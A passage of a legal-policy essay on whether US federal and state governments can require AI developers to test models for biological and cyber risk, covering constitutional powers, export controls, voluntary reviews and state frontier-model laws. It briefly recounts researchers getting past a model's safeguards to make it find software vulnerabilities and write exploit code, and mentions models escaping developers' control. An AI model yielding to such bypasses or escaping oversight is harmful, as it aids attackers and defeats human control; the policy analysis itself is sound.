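The law on such private activity may soon change. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider a federal ban on distilling liquor at home (CBS News, *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor*, 2026). A Texas district court had struck down the ban partly on Commerce Clause grounds, according to a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale legal blog. In April the Fifth Circuit also ruled against the ban, but it relied on the taxing power and did not consider the Commerce Clause (law professor Somin, *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, 2026). In its petition, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) also asks only about the taxing power. But Barnett (2026), the law professor who argued the losing side in *Raich*, has filed a brief urging the Court to overrule that decision,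 or at least to hold that it does not cover purely local, non-economic activity.

The justices could decide the case on the taxing power and leave *Raich* unchanged. If they narrowed *Raich*, a mandate could still cover the company, the small firm and probably the university, because their models cross state lines. Rules on purely internal use would be the most vulnerable, especially for developers that sell nothing.

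### The Biological Weapons Convention

For biology, Congress has a second possible source of power. The United States is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents for hostile use. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures, consistent with its constitution, to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory. Congress carried out part of this duty in 1990, when it made developing or possessing biological weapons a federal crime.

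*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) shows that a treaty can expand what Congress may do. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they found no listed power to support it. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress may pass the laws needed to give effect to a valid treaty. On that reasoning, the Convention could support a duty to test the university's free model, or even the hobbyist's private one, whether or not either counts as commerce.

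It is uncertain how far the treaty argument extends. Article IV mentions agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and model weights do not clearly fit any of these categories. The government would have to defend testing as a way to prevent people from acquiring the weapons. Courts usually give Congress considerable freedom in choosing its means, but a challenger could cite Article X, which requires parties to avoid hampering peaceful biological work. The Convention also does not address cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control, both of which the FRONTIER Act covers. Finally, a treaty cannot remove constitutional rights, as a plurality of the Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), so any free speech objection to a hold on release would remain.

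In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court showed how it might avoid the constitutional question. Carol Anne Bond had put irritant chemicals on the door knob, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Six justices held that the statute did not cover her, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to treat an ordinary local assault as a chemical weapons offence. They left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond and that applying it to her was unconstitutional. Those three votes are a reason not to let a mandate depend on the treaty alone.

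After *Bond*, a mandate based on the Convention would need to be explicit. Congress should name Article IV as a source of its authority and explain in findings how the tested capabilities could help someone acquire a biological weapon. If it wants the mandate to cover internal use and free release by nonprofits, it should say so in the text, since a judge may refuse to read a general phrase that broadly. It should also exclude minor local harm. The FRONTIER Act already excludes such harm by defining catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the July text does not mention the Convention.

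### The select agent rules as a precedent

Congress already regulates some biological research closely through the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties outside this program. In 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress told health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it extended the controls to possession and use.

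A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI vets everyone who will have access, the laboratory must write safety and security plans, and government inspectors check that it follows them. Universities must comply even if they sell nothing. Possessing a listed agent without registering is a crime, so registration is in effect an approval requirement.

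The rules are good precedent for vetting and inspecting academic laboratories, but weaker precedent for regulating software. Officials can list pathogens by name, and inspectors can count vials. Nobody knows which models belong on a comparable list until someone has tested them, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. The rules cover some genetic material, but not the same sequences stored as data.

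The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service reports that the policy applies to plans to make or modify certain dangerous agents using the results of computer work, but does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. A court may also treat publishing software, unlike storing bacteria, as speech.

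In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration, because the criminal statute's cross-reference to the programme's official list no longer covered ricin. Congress amended the statute the following year. An AI statute that tied penalties to a particular list of models or tests could fail in the same way once an agency replaced the list.

### Conditions on federal research money

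Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives out, but recipients can refuse the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the funding, and not be coercive or require anything unconstitutional. In *NFIB*, seven justices held that it was coercive to threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which made up over a tenth of the average state's budget, for refusing to expand the programme.

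The government already uses funding conditions in biology. The Congressional Research Service reports that a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Congress could go further and require a university that builds a biological model with a federal grant to test it before publishing the weights. The government would then not need to prove that releasing a model for free is commerce.

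Free speech law limits the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. Yet in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress deny funds to an entire university if its law school shut out military recruiters, reasoning that Congress could have required access directly. A testing condition limited to models built with grant money would be legally safer than one covering everything a funded university publishes.

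The government also has less freedom over grants it has already awarded. In November 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's appeal over cancelled grants to University of California researchers, with $59 million at stake, according to International Business Times' *Supreme Court Rejects Trump's DEI Funding Appeal* (2026). The rejection left a lower-court order in place while the lawsuit continues. The dispute concerns executive-branch cancellations, so it casts little doubt on a clear condition that Congress writes into future grants.

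Funding conditions are least useful for regulating the most capable models. The large company can train its chatbot model without a federal grant, and the small firm may never apply for one. The university is the most likely of the three to need the money, but the evidence of uplift is weakest for its genome model.

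## What the president can require without a new statute

Congress has not used its power to require testing, so presidents have turned to statutes written for other purposes. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order to a private company needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had given him no such power.

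Two administrations have used existing statutes against AI developers. In 2023 President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make them report test results. In June 2026 the Trump administration's use of export control law took two models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry towards national defence. It has since widened the Act to cover other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when this helps to administer the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to study industries important to defence, and that its last study of the AI sector dated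 from 1994.

President Biden used the power in a new way in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed Commerce to collect reports from companies building the largest models, with a lower size threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report how they trained each model, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and what red-teaming had found, including any results on biological weapons. The order did not itself require them to run any tests. Commerce had begun requiring reports by late January 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reporting that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule and before any court had ruled on the order.

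Lawyers disagree about whether section 705 could support even a reporting duty. Critics of the order objected that the Act exists to promote production rather than restrict it, and that AI is not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both objections legally dubious, but it concedes that the order was unusual because its reporting duty had no end date, while earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reads the power more narrowly, as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and argues that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly under any part of the Act.

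The text of section 705 supports a reporting requirement more strongly than a testing requirement. It allows officials to inspect property, so the government could argue that testing a model is a kind of inspection. But the inspection would have to serve the administration of the Act, and the section does not let officials delay a release.

Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the president allocate scarce materials among companies and require them to put defence contracts first. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory reserve chips for developers that meet safety requirements, or order other developers to work on something else. It considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators, which is very different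 from stopping a company from releasing a product.

Section 708 would be more useful to supporters of voluntary testing. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out an agreement the president has approved, so competing developers could agree on a common test or a common delay after a bad result. But these powers are temporary, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. A testing programme built on the Act would depend on Congress renewing it every few years.

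### Export controls and the Anthropic directive

Unlike section 705, export control law lets officials stop a transaction until they license it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so it can require a licence too. Commerce can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

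On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had released these two versions of its newest model three days earlier. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

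The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter gave. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

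The government's security rationale was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. If hostile users could access the model's full hacking ability by the same method, a slow public rulemaking would have given them months to use it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this worry a factual basis. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. That evidence comes from the party with the most to lose, but Anthropic added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had examined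 its safeguards and also judged them extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Commerce allowed a group of trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials thus negotiated much of what a testing statute might have required, but only from one company.

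The directive's legal footing was weak, because using a hosted model may not be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that Commerce wrote in 2016 that merely potential access does not count. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

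Commerce's own past advice also counts against it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, while the military-intelligence regulation applies only to particular countries.

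No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions about what they called a significant new application of export control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

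Commerce would have a better-fitting rule for a dangerous biological model. The Institute for Law & AI describes "catch-all" controls that require a licence to export an item if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that someone will use it to make biological weapons. Those controls still depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient, and they don't let Commerce regulate an American's use of the model in the United States.

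Export rules also generally exempt software and data published without restrictions on further sharing. The university could therefore post its genome model for anyone to download, while the company might have to suspend a chatbot that it could have withdrawn later anyway. Yet the policy case for holding back release is strongest for open weights, which can't be recalled once downloaded. Commerce could try to rewrite the exemption, but it would then have to defend a restriction on publishing.

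### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

The administration's other measures in 2026 were formally voluntary. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that planned a more formal process. The National Security Agency was to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Under this definition, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

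Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the voluntary framework, and Commerce relied on a different authority when it wrote to Anthropic ten days later.

OpenAI, the next developer to launch a major model, was more cautious. At officials' request, it first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

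In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) describes a 30-day review in which the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and apparently limit its use even by the developer's own staff. If that is right, the review would cover some of the internal use that release rules do not. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models, and some worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

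On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also left room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. An executive order of the same day dealt only with terminology, making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

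The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work a month before the standards exist.

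The dated commitments include no biological tests. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different danger. There is no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a developer that advertised an audit it never had, but it could not make a developer hire an auditor.

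### How courts would read the old statutes

If a president used any of these powers to impose a general testing duty, developers would argue that Congress never granted that much authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. A testing duty based on section 705 would have similar weaknesses, because the provision is old and obscure, the industry is enormous, and Congress has considered several bills on the subject without passing one.

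The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 makes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act a less promising basis for mandatory testing. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports and other foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Trump had used it to impose tariffs, but the Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize them. Domestic testing of AI models is further from the Act's text than tariffs are. The Act also exempts "informational materials", as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and a developer could claim that a model or its answers fall within that exemption. Even before the June directive, Ball and Frazier thought courts would reject a compulsory review system based on this Act or on the Communications Act of 1934.

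The six justices in the tariff majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on it and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three found the statute's ordinary meaning enough to decide the case. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs at all. A developer fighting an export control would therefore do better to argue from the words of the statute than to rely on the doctrine alone.

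*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) strengthens such textual arguments. Federal officials had required herring fishermen to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, much as an AI mandate might require developers to pay for auditors. The fishing statute did not clearly allow the charge, but lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, particularly if the agency has held it consistently, but Commerce's earlier opinions on remote access to software conflict with the reading a mandate would need.

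A challenger may still have trouble getting a court to consider the point. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that *Loper Bright* interpreted and that people normally use to sue agencies. The challenger would have to bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, an argument courts seldom accept. Commerce could therefore act on a doubtful reading for weeks or months before a judge corrected it.

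### Informal pressure and the case for voluntary testing

A company that fears officials may comply with their demands even when those demands have no sound legal basis. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its gun advocacy and offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten a private party with legal action to make it punish or suppress someone's speech.

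OpenAI's limited launch shows some signs of coercion. The request came from a government that had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier and could have sent OpenAI the same letter. But a claim under *Vullo* would need evidence that the request carried a threat and that officials wanted to suppress expression rather than reduce the risk of a cyberattack. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not sue.

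Anthropic might find it easier to argue that officials were punishing it. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after the two disagreed over military use of its models, and they have been litigating the designation in federal court. Just Security reports that the designation led some people to suspect the government of also targeting Anthropic with the export directive. But suspicion about motive would not win a case, and Anthropic itself called the directive a misunderstanding.

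Two think tanks that rarely agree about regulation have criticized the administration's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing", because officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that secrecy would let a president favor an ally's company, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. It does not allege that either has happened.

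Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval for AI. But he argues that the informal system may be worse, because a regulator acting under a statute must at least apply technical criteria, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He also infers that companies that refuse testing will face retaliation. The Anthropic episode is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had cooperated. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, the episode shows a different defect in the informal system, which is that an informal clearance gives a developer no protection three days later.

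Ball and Frazier, who wrote a month before the June order, proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. CAISI could then warn the government's cybersecurity agency, which could use an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The leading developers already shared models with CAISI, and none would want to explain why it had skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of attacks. The arrangement needs no new legislation, and evaluators can replace an outdated test without an act of Congress.

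A short warning is less valuable in biology, though. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer, so the main immediate benefit might be better screening of DNA orders. Incentives to test are also weaker outside the leading companies. A small firm that adapts an open-weight model has no relationship with CAISI to protect, and few people would notice if it skipped a test.

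### What only Congress can supply

The government would need a new statute to make an unwilling developer test a model for biological risk and to keep the model from American users until the testing is done. Section 705 may support a duty to report results, and export controls can restrict foreign access, but even combined they do not give the government that power. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether Commerce can control foreign use of hosted models, but it would not change the law on domestic release or testing.

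A statute would also last longer. The 2023 reporting duty ended when a new president took office, and the next president could drop the 2026 framework as easily. If the requirement may end after an election, developers have reason to put off building testing teams, and evaluators have reason to put off developing better biological tests.

There is more agreement on the need for a statute than the politics might suggest. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Londoño wants a narrower statute confined to significant risks. Even on the day it switched off its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

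Congress could bind the government as well as developers. It could set a deadline for each review, require officials to give written reasons for a hold, and let the developer appeal. A president could promise the same things in an executive order, but a developer could not rely on them in court if the order ended, like the 2 June order, with a clause saying it creates no enforceable rights.

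## State testing laws and federal preemption

A state can require AI developers to test their models under its police power, the general authority to protect residents' health and safety. It does not need a specific power listed in the Constitution. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on the police power to uphold a $5 fine on a pastor who had refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak. State testing laws must still respect constitutional rights. Unlike federal laws, they can also be challenged on the grounds that they interfere with trade between states or that federal law has displaced them.

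### Three laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

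All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 training operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will help someone create a biological weapon. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes any part outsiders played in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

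| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| By the time of release | Public report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments | Similar report | Similar report |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
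| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

These laws require developers to do some testing but let them design the tests. A company that promised a biological evaluation in its framework would violate SB 53 by skipping it. If the company ran the evaluation and got a worrying result, releasing the model anyway would violate the law only if its framework ruled that out.

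The main difference among the three laws is the Illinois audit, which has no counterpart in the other two (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether the developer complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), not whether the model is safe.

None of the three states can block a release under these laws, although legislators in two of them tried to prohibit some releases. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act, but it was removed in negotiations with the governor. The university's genome model is below the computing threshold, so none of the three laws covers it.

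### The four California bills of September 2026

OpenAI now supports all three laws, and on 9 September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called the strategy "reverse federalism" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Under this approach, states agree on common safeguards and Congress later writes them into federal law.

Newsom signed two of the bills that week, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models. The law takes effect on 1 January, and participation is voluntary for developers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The two laws may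 help create a profession of competent evaluators, which a later mandate would need.

The bill closest to biology was AB 1864, which Newsom signed on 30 September. It requires companies that make custom DNA to verify their customers and check what they send out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It also covers manufacturers of benchtop DNA machines. The California Senate Committee on Health's June analysis, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), put the maximum civil penalty at $1,000, which would be a weak deterrent if it stayed in the final version. The fourth bill, SB 1119, deals with children's use of companion chatbots. It may have been among the child-safety measures Newsom signed on 10 September, which Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning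 teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

None of the four bills requires an AI developer to test a model for biological risk.

### State rules for a national release

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that state laws on frontier models apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. A developer might therefore challenge the laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred from Congress's commerce power that states may not unduly interfere with interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

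The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of the producers' challenge.

Courts are most hostile to laws that discriminate against other states. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Court struck down a ban on importing other states' waste. The pork producers conceded that California treated its own farmers the same as everyone else, and the three AI laws are similarly neutral. Most of the companies that Illinois regulates are based elsewhere, but that is not discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations, even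 though every producer it affected was from out of state. Illinois's law would be vulnerable to challenge if it exempted models trained in Illinois.

The pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* argued mainly that a state may not control business conducted beyond its borders. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect conduct elsewhere, since a great many ordinary laws do. The majority distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. SB 53 has a small weakness here, because its definition of deploying a model does not mention California. If a Texas developer blocked all Californian users and California fined it for releasing a model in Texas without a report, the developer would have a good defence. A court would probably avoid the problem, though, by reading the law to cover only models that reach California.

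A neutral state law can also fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had in effect ordered a melon grower to build a $200,000 packing plant in the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), three justices thought that judges cannot weigh animal welfare against money. But six indicated that the balancing test still applies, and four of those would have let the pork producers try to prove their case.

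The existing state duties should pass this test easily. Writing a report is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and one document can largely satisfy all three states' requirements. A free speech challenge to the disclosure duties would probably be stronger.

A state approval requirement would be harder to defend, especially for open weights. A company could launch a hosted chatbot everywhere except Illinois while Illinois officials finished their review, much as a pork producer can choose not to sell in California. A developer that publishes weights cannot in practice exclude one state, because anyone who downloads them in Indiana can pass them to someone in Illinois. One state's hold would therefore delay the model for the whole country, and the delays could add up if several states each required their own tests. The state would answer that an outbreak would kill its residents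 wherever the weights were first published. That local interest is strong for a frontier chatbot model but less certain for a genome model, because there is little evidence about uplift from genome models.

Congress could remove this uncertainty, because it can authorize state rules that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. A sentence in a federal statute preserving state testing laws would be enough.

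### Why an executive order does not displace state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. The clause does not list presidential policy. President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out an International Court of Justice ruling in favour of Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave the president that authority.

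Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

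An agency regulation can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. No statute clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission power over what AI developers disclose, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the agency's view of its powers. The president must likewise show that Congress allowed the new condition on broadband grants.

The task force can argue in court that state laws burden interstate commerce, although the pork decision makes that difficult. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing instead that the law violated equal protection. Colorado rewrote the law the following month. The equal protection argument would not help much against SB 53, which does not ask developers to treat people differently by race or sex. As of early December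 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a challenge to any of the three frontier model laws, two of which are not yet in force.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

A federal statute could preempt state testing laws, which the order could not do. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose how they test for and manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or evaluations, or report safety incidents. The audit and evaluation category includes any duty to obtain approval before releasing a model or to give an outside evaluator access to its weights.

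States would keep their general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud. They could regulate businesses and individuals that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for AI that state agencies buy. California could keep its DNA screening law, because DNA suppliers are not AI developers, and probably SB 813, because its assessments are voluntary. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties.

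The word "new" is likely to cause litigation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which suggests that "new" means additional to the federal duties. But a sponsor's summary does not bind a court, and a state could argue that the word means adopted after the federal statute, in which case all three laws would survive. Congress could settle the point by borrowing wording from the federal medical device law, which preempts state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Under that wording, a state could still enforce duties identical to the federal ones.

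Section 9 also leaves a gap for tests that a developer runs itself. The three areas cover disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but a state law that only ordered a developer to test its own model before release fits none of them. Such a law would be hard to enforce because the state could not require the developer to report the results. A developer might also argue that the law obstructed the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument against a lawsuit over missing airbags, even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the suit.

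The effect on biological models is also unclear. Section 9 refers to any "AI model", which would include the university's genome model. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state law on genome models may not concern catastrophic risk. If a court read Section 9 to cover the genome model, neither the states nor the federal government could require an outside evaluation of it under existing law. Congress should specify which reading it intends. The updated version of the bill that Trahan announced in November may change the wording.

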